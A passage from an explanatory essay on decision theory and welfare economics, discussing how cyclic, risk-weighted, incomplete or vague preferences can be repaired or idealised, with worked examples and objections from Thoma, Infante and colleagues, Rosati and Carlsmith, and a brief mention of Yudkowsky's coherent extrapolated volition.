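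According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, partly because he had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good world. One of the main problems the wiki lists for the proposal is that human values may not converge.

### Three ways out of a cycle

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, describes someone who is looking for a flat and cares about size, commute and nature.

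| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance to nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park flat | Small | Medium | Close |
| Central flat | Medium | Short | Far |
| Large flat | Large | Long | Medium |

Suppose someone compares flats by size, commute and closeness to nature, and prefers whichever of two flats is better in more of these respects. The central flat is bigger than the park flat and has a shorter commute. The large flat is bigger than the central flat and closer to nature. But the park flat has a shorter commute than the large flat and is closer to nature, so this person's preferences form a cycle.

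Thoma grants that she ought to get out of this cycle of preferences. Otherwise, an estate agent could charge her a small fee for each change of mind until she was back with the flat she started with. But, as Fishburn pointed out about such cycles, reversing any one of the three preferences would break the cycle.

| What she weighs slightly more | Resulting order, best first | Preference she gives up |
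|---|---|---|
| Size | Large, central, park | Park flat over large flat |
| Commute | Central, park, large | Large flat over central flat |
| Nature | Park, large, central | Central flat over park flat |

Each order keeps two of her preferences and puts a different flat first. If we give each flat 3 points for a consideration on which it is best, 2 where it is in the middle and 1 where it is worst, every flat totals 6 points, and giving one consideration slightly more weight produces one of these orders. She could also decide that the flats are equally good, but then she would give up all three preferences.

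The axioms contain no rule that she should drop her weakest preference. Suppose she would pay €30 a month extra for the central flat instead of the park flat, €20 for the large flat instead of the central one, and only €5 for the park flat instead of the large one. Dropping the last preference would disturb her least, but its weakness does not show that it is the mistaken one.

The threat of losing money does not determine a preference order either. Infante and colleagues point out that someone who never exchanges anything cannot lose money to the estate agent, whatever she thinks of the flats. A commenter on *Against utility functions* adds that the threat depends on a standard of loss. A bookmaker has one because he wants money. But a man might want a relationship whenever he is single and want to be single whenever he is in one. Whether he loses by switching depends on what he thinks his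 life should be like, so he needs a preference about his preferences.

### Repairing choices about risk

The woman whose utility is proportional to money, but who weights probabilities, values a coin toss for $100 at about $42.10. Independence therefore requires her to value a 25% chance of $100 the same as a coin toss for $42.10. She values the first at $29.10 and the second at $17.70, so she isn't coherent.

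We can make her coherent by removing the weighting, or keep her answer of $42.10 and change her utilities to fit it. The second approach can follow her answers about either coin tosses or single lotteries.

| Repair | Value of a 25% chance of $100 | Value of a coin toss for $100 | Value of a coin toss for $42.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $29.10 | $42.10 | $17.70 |
| Remove the weighting | $25.00 | $50.00 | $21.05 |
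| Bend utility to fit her coin tosses | $17.70 | $42.10 | $17.70 |
| Bend utility to fit her single lotteries | $29.10 | $42.10 | $29.10 |

The bottom three rows all satisfy the axioms, but they lead to different choices. If someone offers her either $20 or a 25% chance of $100, she should take the $20 according to the third row and the gamble according to the second and fourth. We can't choose between the rows by picking the smallest change, because which change is smallest depends on what we count. Removing the weighting changes every value in the table but doesn't change how she feels about money. Either way of curving her utility function keeps two of her three answers, but implies that a dollar matters more to her at some levels than at others, which wasn't true of her before the repair.

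Bleichrodt and colleagues treat probability weighting as a mistake and remove it, but Infante and colleagues ask where the mistake is. Under Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, the step from a 99% chance to certainty has a weight of about 0.088, while the step from 10% to 11% has a weight of only 0.009. Someone who weights the steps this way doesn't have false beliefs about them. If you told her that a prize had a 1% chance, she would still say its chance was 1%. Thoma adds that removing the weights makes people neutral about risk, which the axioms don't require.

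If the woman came to see her weighting as something like an optical illusion, it would be better to remove it, but if she considered it sensible caution, it would be better to bend her utility function instead. She may have no view, though, and Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact determines which repair would reflect a person's real attitude to risk.

Savage faced such a choice himself when he first saw Allais's problem. In his version, he preferred a certain $500,000 in one pair of gambles and a long shot at $2.5 million in the other, as most people do. Together, these two preferences violate his own axioms.

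He then imagined all four gambles as draws from the same 100 tickets and noticed that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either decision. Both decisions therefore depended on whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his preference for the long shot and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with Savage revising his preferences, but they deny that the revision shows what he had really preferred all along. He consulted a third preference, which he trusted more than the other two, and he himself called such decisions a matter of reflection rather than deduction. His revised preferences place the utility of $500,000 more than ten-elevenths of the way from the utility of nothing to that of $2.5 million. If he had trusted his preference for the long shot instead, it would have been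 less than ten-elevenths.

### Gaps and sets of pairs

Sometimes a person's preferences are missing rather than in conflict. Suppose the central building has flats of every size from 40 to 80 square metres. The flat-hunter prefers the park flat to the smallest central flat and prefers the largest central flat to the park flat, but has no opinion when the central flat is between 50 and 65 square metres. She can't say that all the flats in this range are exactly as good as the park flat, because she prefers a central flat of 65 square metres to one of 50. Completeness requires a definite size at which her preference switches, and any size in this range fits everything else she thinks.

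Vague desires create similar gaps. In another of Thoma's examples, someone wants a tasteful flat and compares a series of flats that runs from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful, each differing only slightly from the next in its fittings. She is indifferent between neighbouring flats, because replacing one ornate door handle can't make a tacky flat tasteful, but she prefers the last flat to the first. To satisfy transitivity, she must prefer at least one flat to its neighbour even though she sees no difference in taste. With 50 replacements, she could draw the line in 50 places.

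Instead of filling the gaps, a theorist can represent her by a set of probability–utility pairs. She prefers act *f* to act *g* exactly when

Σ *P*(*s*) · *U*(*s*, *f*(*s*)) > Σ *P*(*s*) · *U*(*s*, *g*(*s*)) for every pair (*P*, *U*) in the set.

If a person's pairs of probability and utility functions rank two options differently, she has no preference between them. Suppose a walker's credence in rain is between 0.5 and 0.7, and her utility for carrying an umbrella is between 4 and 6, with a soaking fixed at 0 and free hands at 10.

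| Credence in rain | Utility of carrying umbrella | Value of taking it | Value of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Leaving the umbrella is better on one of these pairs, so she has no preference. If a forecast raised every credence in her set above 0.6, leaving it would be worth less than 4 on every pair, so she would prefer to take it. So an imprecise person can still have many definite preferences.

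In 1995 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed how to derive such a set from preferences that satisfy a version of the usual axioms without completeness. They didn't assume that the imprecision was all in the person's beliefs or all in her values. In 2013 Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni gave axioms that distinguish three cases: several credence functions with several utility functions, several credence functions with one utility function, and one credence function with several utility functions.

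Replacing a single probability-utility pair with a set of pairs does not solve the problem of state-dependent utility. An observer can rescale every pair in the walker's set, just as he could rescale a single pair, without changing her preferences or the gaps in them. To get a definite set, the theorist still has to assume that utilities are the same, or almost the same, in every state.

An observer who sees only her preferences between two options at a time may also be unable to tell which credences are in the set. Suppose one person accepts only two credences in rain, 0.2 and 0.8, while another accepts every credence from 0.2 to 0.8. If one act is better than another at both 0.2 and 0.8, it is also better at every credence between them, so these two people have the same preferences between any two acts. Their choices can differ when they are offered three options at once: a utility of 1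 if it rains, a utility of 1 if it stays dry, or a certain 0.55. At a credence of 0.5, each bet is worth 0.5 and the certain option is best, but at 0.2 or 0.8 one of the bets is worth 0.8. If both people choose only options that are best at some credence they accept, only the second could choose the certain 0.55.

Someone with a set of credence-utility pairs can reach a single pair by averaging if she accepts every combination of the credences and utilities in her set, as the walker does. Averaging usually fails if she is torn between two complete outlooks. Suppose she sometimes sees the world as Carla does, with Carla's opinions about the weather and Carla's tastes, and at other times as Dan does. If she can also visit the castle, Mongin's result about groups applies to her. She then has to adopt one outlook entirely if she is to have one credence function and state-independent utilities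 while keeping every preference on which the two outlooks agree.

### What an idealisation has to settle

An idealisation can produce a single utility function only if it settles which outcomes count as the same, how to resolve conflicts and fill gaps, which credences to start from, which decision rule to use, and which prizes have the same value in every state. Better information helps answer some of these questions, and careful reflection helps answer others.

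A person can mostly settle by reflection which outcomes are the same. In an example that Infante and colleagues take from the literature on nudges, Joe chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. His choices are inconsistent only if "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" are the same outcome. The economist Michael Bacharach remarked that decision theory has no "unproblematically given 'same things'", but Joe would probably agree that the cake's position doesn't matter to him. A restaurant's decor is harder to judge because, as Thoma notes, it may change the experience of eating there. If someone can't say whether it does, the observer has to stipulate an answer.

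Information can sometimes resolve a conflict or fill a gap. After a month in each flat, the flat-hunter might find that she can't bear the long commute. But she may know everything about the flats and still not know how much space is worth an hour on the train. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had workers choose snacks for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks in the late afternoon, when they were hungrier. The time of the choice seems irrelevant to what they should eat a week later, but this doesn't show whether the apple or the chocolate bar was the mistake. The workers knew both snacks well, so they had little left to learn.

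A person's starting credences are harder to supply. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler 2004) describes a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors are too stupid to recognise his ideas. He may satisfy all of Savage's axioms and update his credences correctly, but he is deluded. More evidence won't help him, because he gives zero credence to being wrong about his ability, and no evidence can raise a credence of zero.

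What is known about other students might give the student a better starting point. But economists often want the states to describe everything relevant, including all the information a person could ever receive. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out that a person's starting credences must then describe what she believed before she had any information, so she has nothing to base them on. For a smaller problem, such as a medical prognosis, past cases can supply reasonable credences.

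Evidence brings many people's credences together if they agree about what it shows and none of them has ruled out the truth. Suppose the wife sees five independent signs, each four times as likely if her husband will recover as if he won't. Her credence that he will recover rises from 10% to 99.1% on one pair and from 90% to 99.99% on the other, so the two pairs now give nearly the same probability. But they still differ as much as before in how much more a dollar is worth to her if he recovers, and her bets still fit both.

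Complete information would make starting credences unnecessary, but it would also remove a source of evidence about the wife's utilities. If she knew that her husband would recover, she would care only about what she got in that case, so we could not learn from her bets how much money would matter to her if he stayed paralysed. An adviser of Railton's kind also knows what will happen, while the actual wife has to act without knowing, so the adviser's wishes for her may be a poor guide to how much risk she should take.

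No fact about the weather or the disease bears on the decision rule. Savage kept expected utility after reflection, but a commenter on *Against utility functions* observes that many intelligent people keep violating the axioms even after being shown that they do, and suggests that the axioms may be wrong. Thoma finds the arguments from avoidable losses the most persuasive case for expected utility. Someone who accepts those arguments can regard expected utility as a requirement of reason, but anyone else who builds it into an idealised person is assuming it.

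Whether a prize has constant value depends on what the person cares about, so reflection is more promising than evidence about the world. The wife could imagine taking a holiday with her husband if he recovered, then imagine spending the same money if he didn't, and ask how much more the holiday would mean to her. She might well be confident that it would mean more but unable to choose between 60 and 100 times as much. If nothing else in her attitudes favours one figure over the other, an observer who wants a single utility function has to pick a figure for her.

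### The inner rational agent

Economists who practise preference purification usually claim to uncover preferences rather than invent them. Infante and colleagues argue that this claim requires each person to have an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. They know of no evidence for such an agent.

To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control, but with Joe's feelings. He knows exactly how much better the fruit would be for his health and how much more he would enjoy the cake. Suppose these facts don't determine which is better overall. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter. Infante and colleagues can't find any principle of sound reasoning that he would violate by taking it. His choices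 could therefore depend on the display just as Joe's do.

If reason required SuperReasoner to have a complete ranking, he could make one up, but the cafeteria's director could not learn from it what Joe had wanted all along. Even Daniel Hausman, who defends preference purification as a way to measure welfare, denies that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking.

Infante and colleagues doubt that the inner agent is the slow, reflective thinking psychologists call System 2 and the shell is the fast, automatic System 1. System 2 evolved later and seems to help when System 1 runs into difficulty, so there is no reason to assume that it could work out a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

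Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends preference purification without supposing that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside each person. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. He argues that structural rationality can explain what purified preferences are.

Thoma also thinks purified preferences are best understood as those a person ought to have, not hidden ones she already has. But she argues that this doesn't make them unique. If a couple ought to choose one name for their child, it doesn't follow that one name is already the right one. Similarly, the flat-hunter may be required to settle on a single ranking even though several would be equally acceptable. Thoma calls it the precision fallacy to infer, from the fact that someone ought to have precise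 preferences, that we can measure her welfare precisely.

Her argument applies only where a person's attitudes really are indeterminate, not where someone has a clear aim and makes an error in pursuing it. Infante and colleagues give the example of customers who buy the same electricity from a more expensive supplier because the tariffs are confusing. These customers would almost certainly prefer to pay less.

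Thoma argues that the flat-hunter's good might remain indeterminate even if she chose a ranking. If she chose it by deciding how much she cares about space, she would have changed her underlying desires, and the ranking would express them. But she might have picked it arbitrarily, just to avoid paying the estate agent repeatedly. Her choices would then have a precise utility function, but her desires would be as vague as before.

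Infante and colleagues suggest that economists describe what they do as regularising preferences instead of purifying them. They compare regularising to applying a model of unemployment in which every worker has one home. Some real people have two addresses and others have none, so a researcher using the model has to assign each of them a home. The assignment may be useful, but nobody would claim to have discovered where these people truly live. A physician could likewise construct consistent utilities for an unconscious patient without claiming that the patient ever held them.

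### Objections to the ideal adviser

The full-information accounts don't need an inner agent, because they appeal to what a person would want if she were fully informed. But it isn't clear that anyone could be. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of all the lives a person might lead, including how each would seem to her as she lived it. Some of these points of view are hard to combine. Suppose a villager is content because she has never seen a city. A woman can't know that contentment from the inside while also knowing city life from the inside. She could experience the two one after the other, but the order might affect what she came to value, and someone would have to choose the order.

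Murphy (1999) reports a related objection by David Sobel, that full information removes limitations that help shape our capacity to value things as we do. For example, someone who knew everything might have no use for curiosity or surprise, and might then be a poor judge of a life that contained them.

Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. Norlin (1995) explains that, for Rosati, a person's good must connect with what she cares about. If a woman learned that full information would make her cynical, she could reasonably reply that she doesn't want to be that kind of person and has no reason to follow a cynic's advice.

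In the thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to this objection that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are part of her motivations. If so, the adviser should start with them too. This is a good answer when her ideals are clear. But if she wants to be both more ambitious and more content, the adviser inherits that conflict, and more information may not resolve it.

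Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, discusses the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. He had long regarded this view as his best guess about ethics, but came to think that it can't supply a privileged standard of value without strong assumptions about how people would turn out. He worries that the view is circular, may give no determinate answer, and makes a person too passive.

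There are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values. We could ask the person which one she would choose, but her actual self may have no opinion, and if we ask an idealised self, we have already picked an idealisation. Carlsmith concludes that people can still make mistakes in pursuing what they already value, and can choose how much authority to give to hypothetical versions of themselves. But they can't leave everything to the person they would become, because they have to take part in creating that person.

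### Convergence, or a set of answers

A defender of idealisation can reply that the method may not matter if all reasonable methods give the same result. This is plausible for the man with the poisoned glass and for Lonnie, since almost any extra knowledge of what they are drinking would change their minds. It is less plausible for Joe's cake or the flat-hunter's commute, where no fact seems to be missing. One can also idealise in small steps, so that the person approves each change before it happens. She would be less likely to end up with values her earlier self would find repugnant, but two series of approved steps could still lead to different values.

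Yudkowsky tried to allow for failures of convergence. He used "spread" for cases when a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable and "muddle" for cases when they contradict one another. He wanted an AI to require more agreement before steering humanity towards a specific future than before avoiding one. If there was too much spread or muddle, the AI should leave the problem open and ask its programmers, or shut down, rather than guess. This precaution is sensible, but it means giving up the hope that idealisation will always produce an answer.

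Even convergent preferences would not be enough. If every reasonable idealisation of the wife made the same bets on her husband's recovery, the 10% and 90% pairs would both still fit those bets. The idealised versions would also have to converge in their beliefs, or in how much money would matter to them if he recovered, and we would have to learn this from something other than their bets.

The other reply is that a set of acceptable utility functions is enough. Thoma recommends this for economists who want to respect people's own views, and cites a method that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009. The method excludes choices that rest on a clear mistake, such as a false belief. It then ranks one option above another if a person prefers it in all contexts, and leaves the two unranked if her preference depends on the context. Economists have used it to evaluate default contributions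 in pension plans, so an incomplete ranking can still guide policy.

Such a set is enough to settle some of the wife's decisions without one true figure. Suppose reflection leaves her sure that a dollar would be worth between 60 and 100 times as much to her if her husband recovered, and she accepts the neurologist's 5% chance of recovery. The most she should pay for the $100,000 policy is then about $24,000 if the figure is 60 and $16,000 if it is 100. She should refuse the policy at $50,000 and buy it at $10,000, whichever utility function in the set we use.

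At $20,000, however, the set doesn't determine an answer. The wife can still decide, but she won't be discovering what she already wanted. If someone else decides for her, that person can easily end up relying on their own values. Thoma suspects that advocates of nudging do this when they assume that people who choose unhealthy food really prefer the healthy kind. She doesn't rule out using such values in public policy, but says officials should then admit that they are no longer just following people's own preferences, and should submit the choice of values to democratic control.
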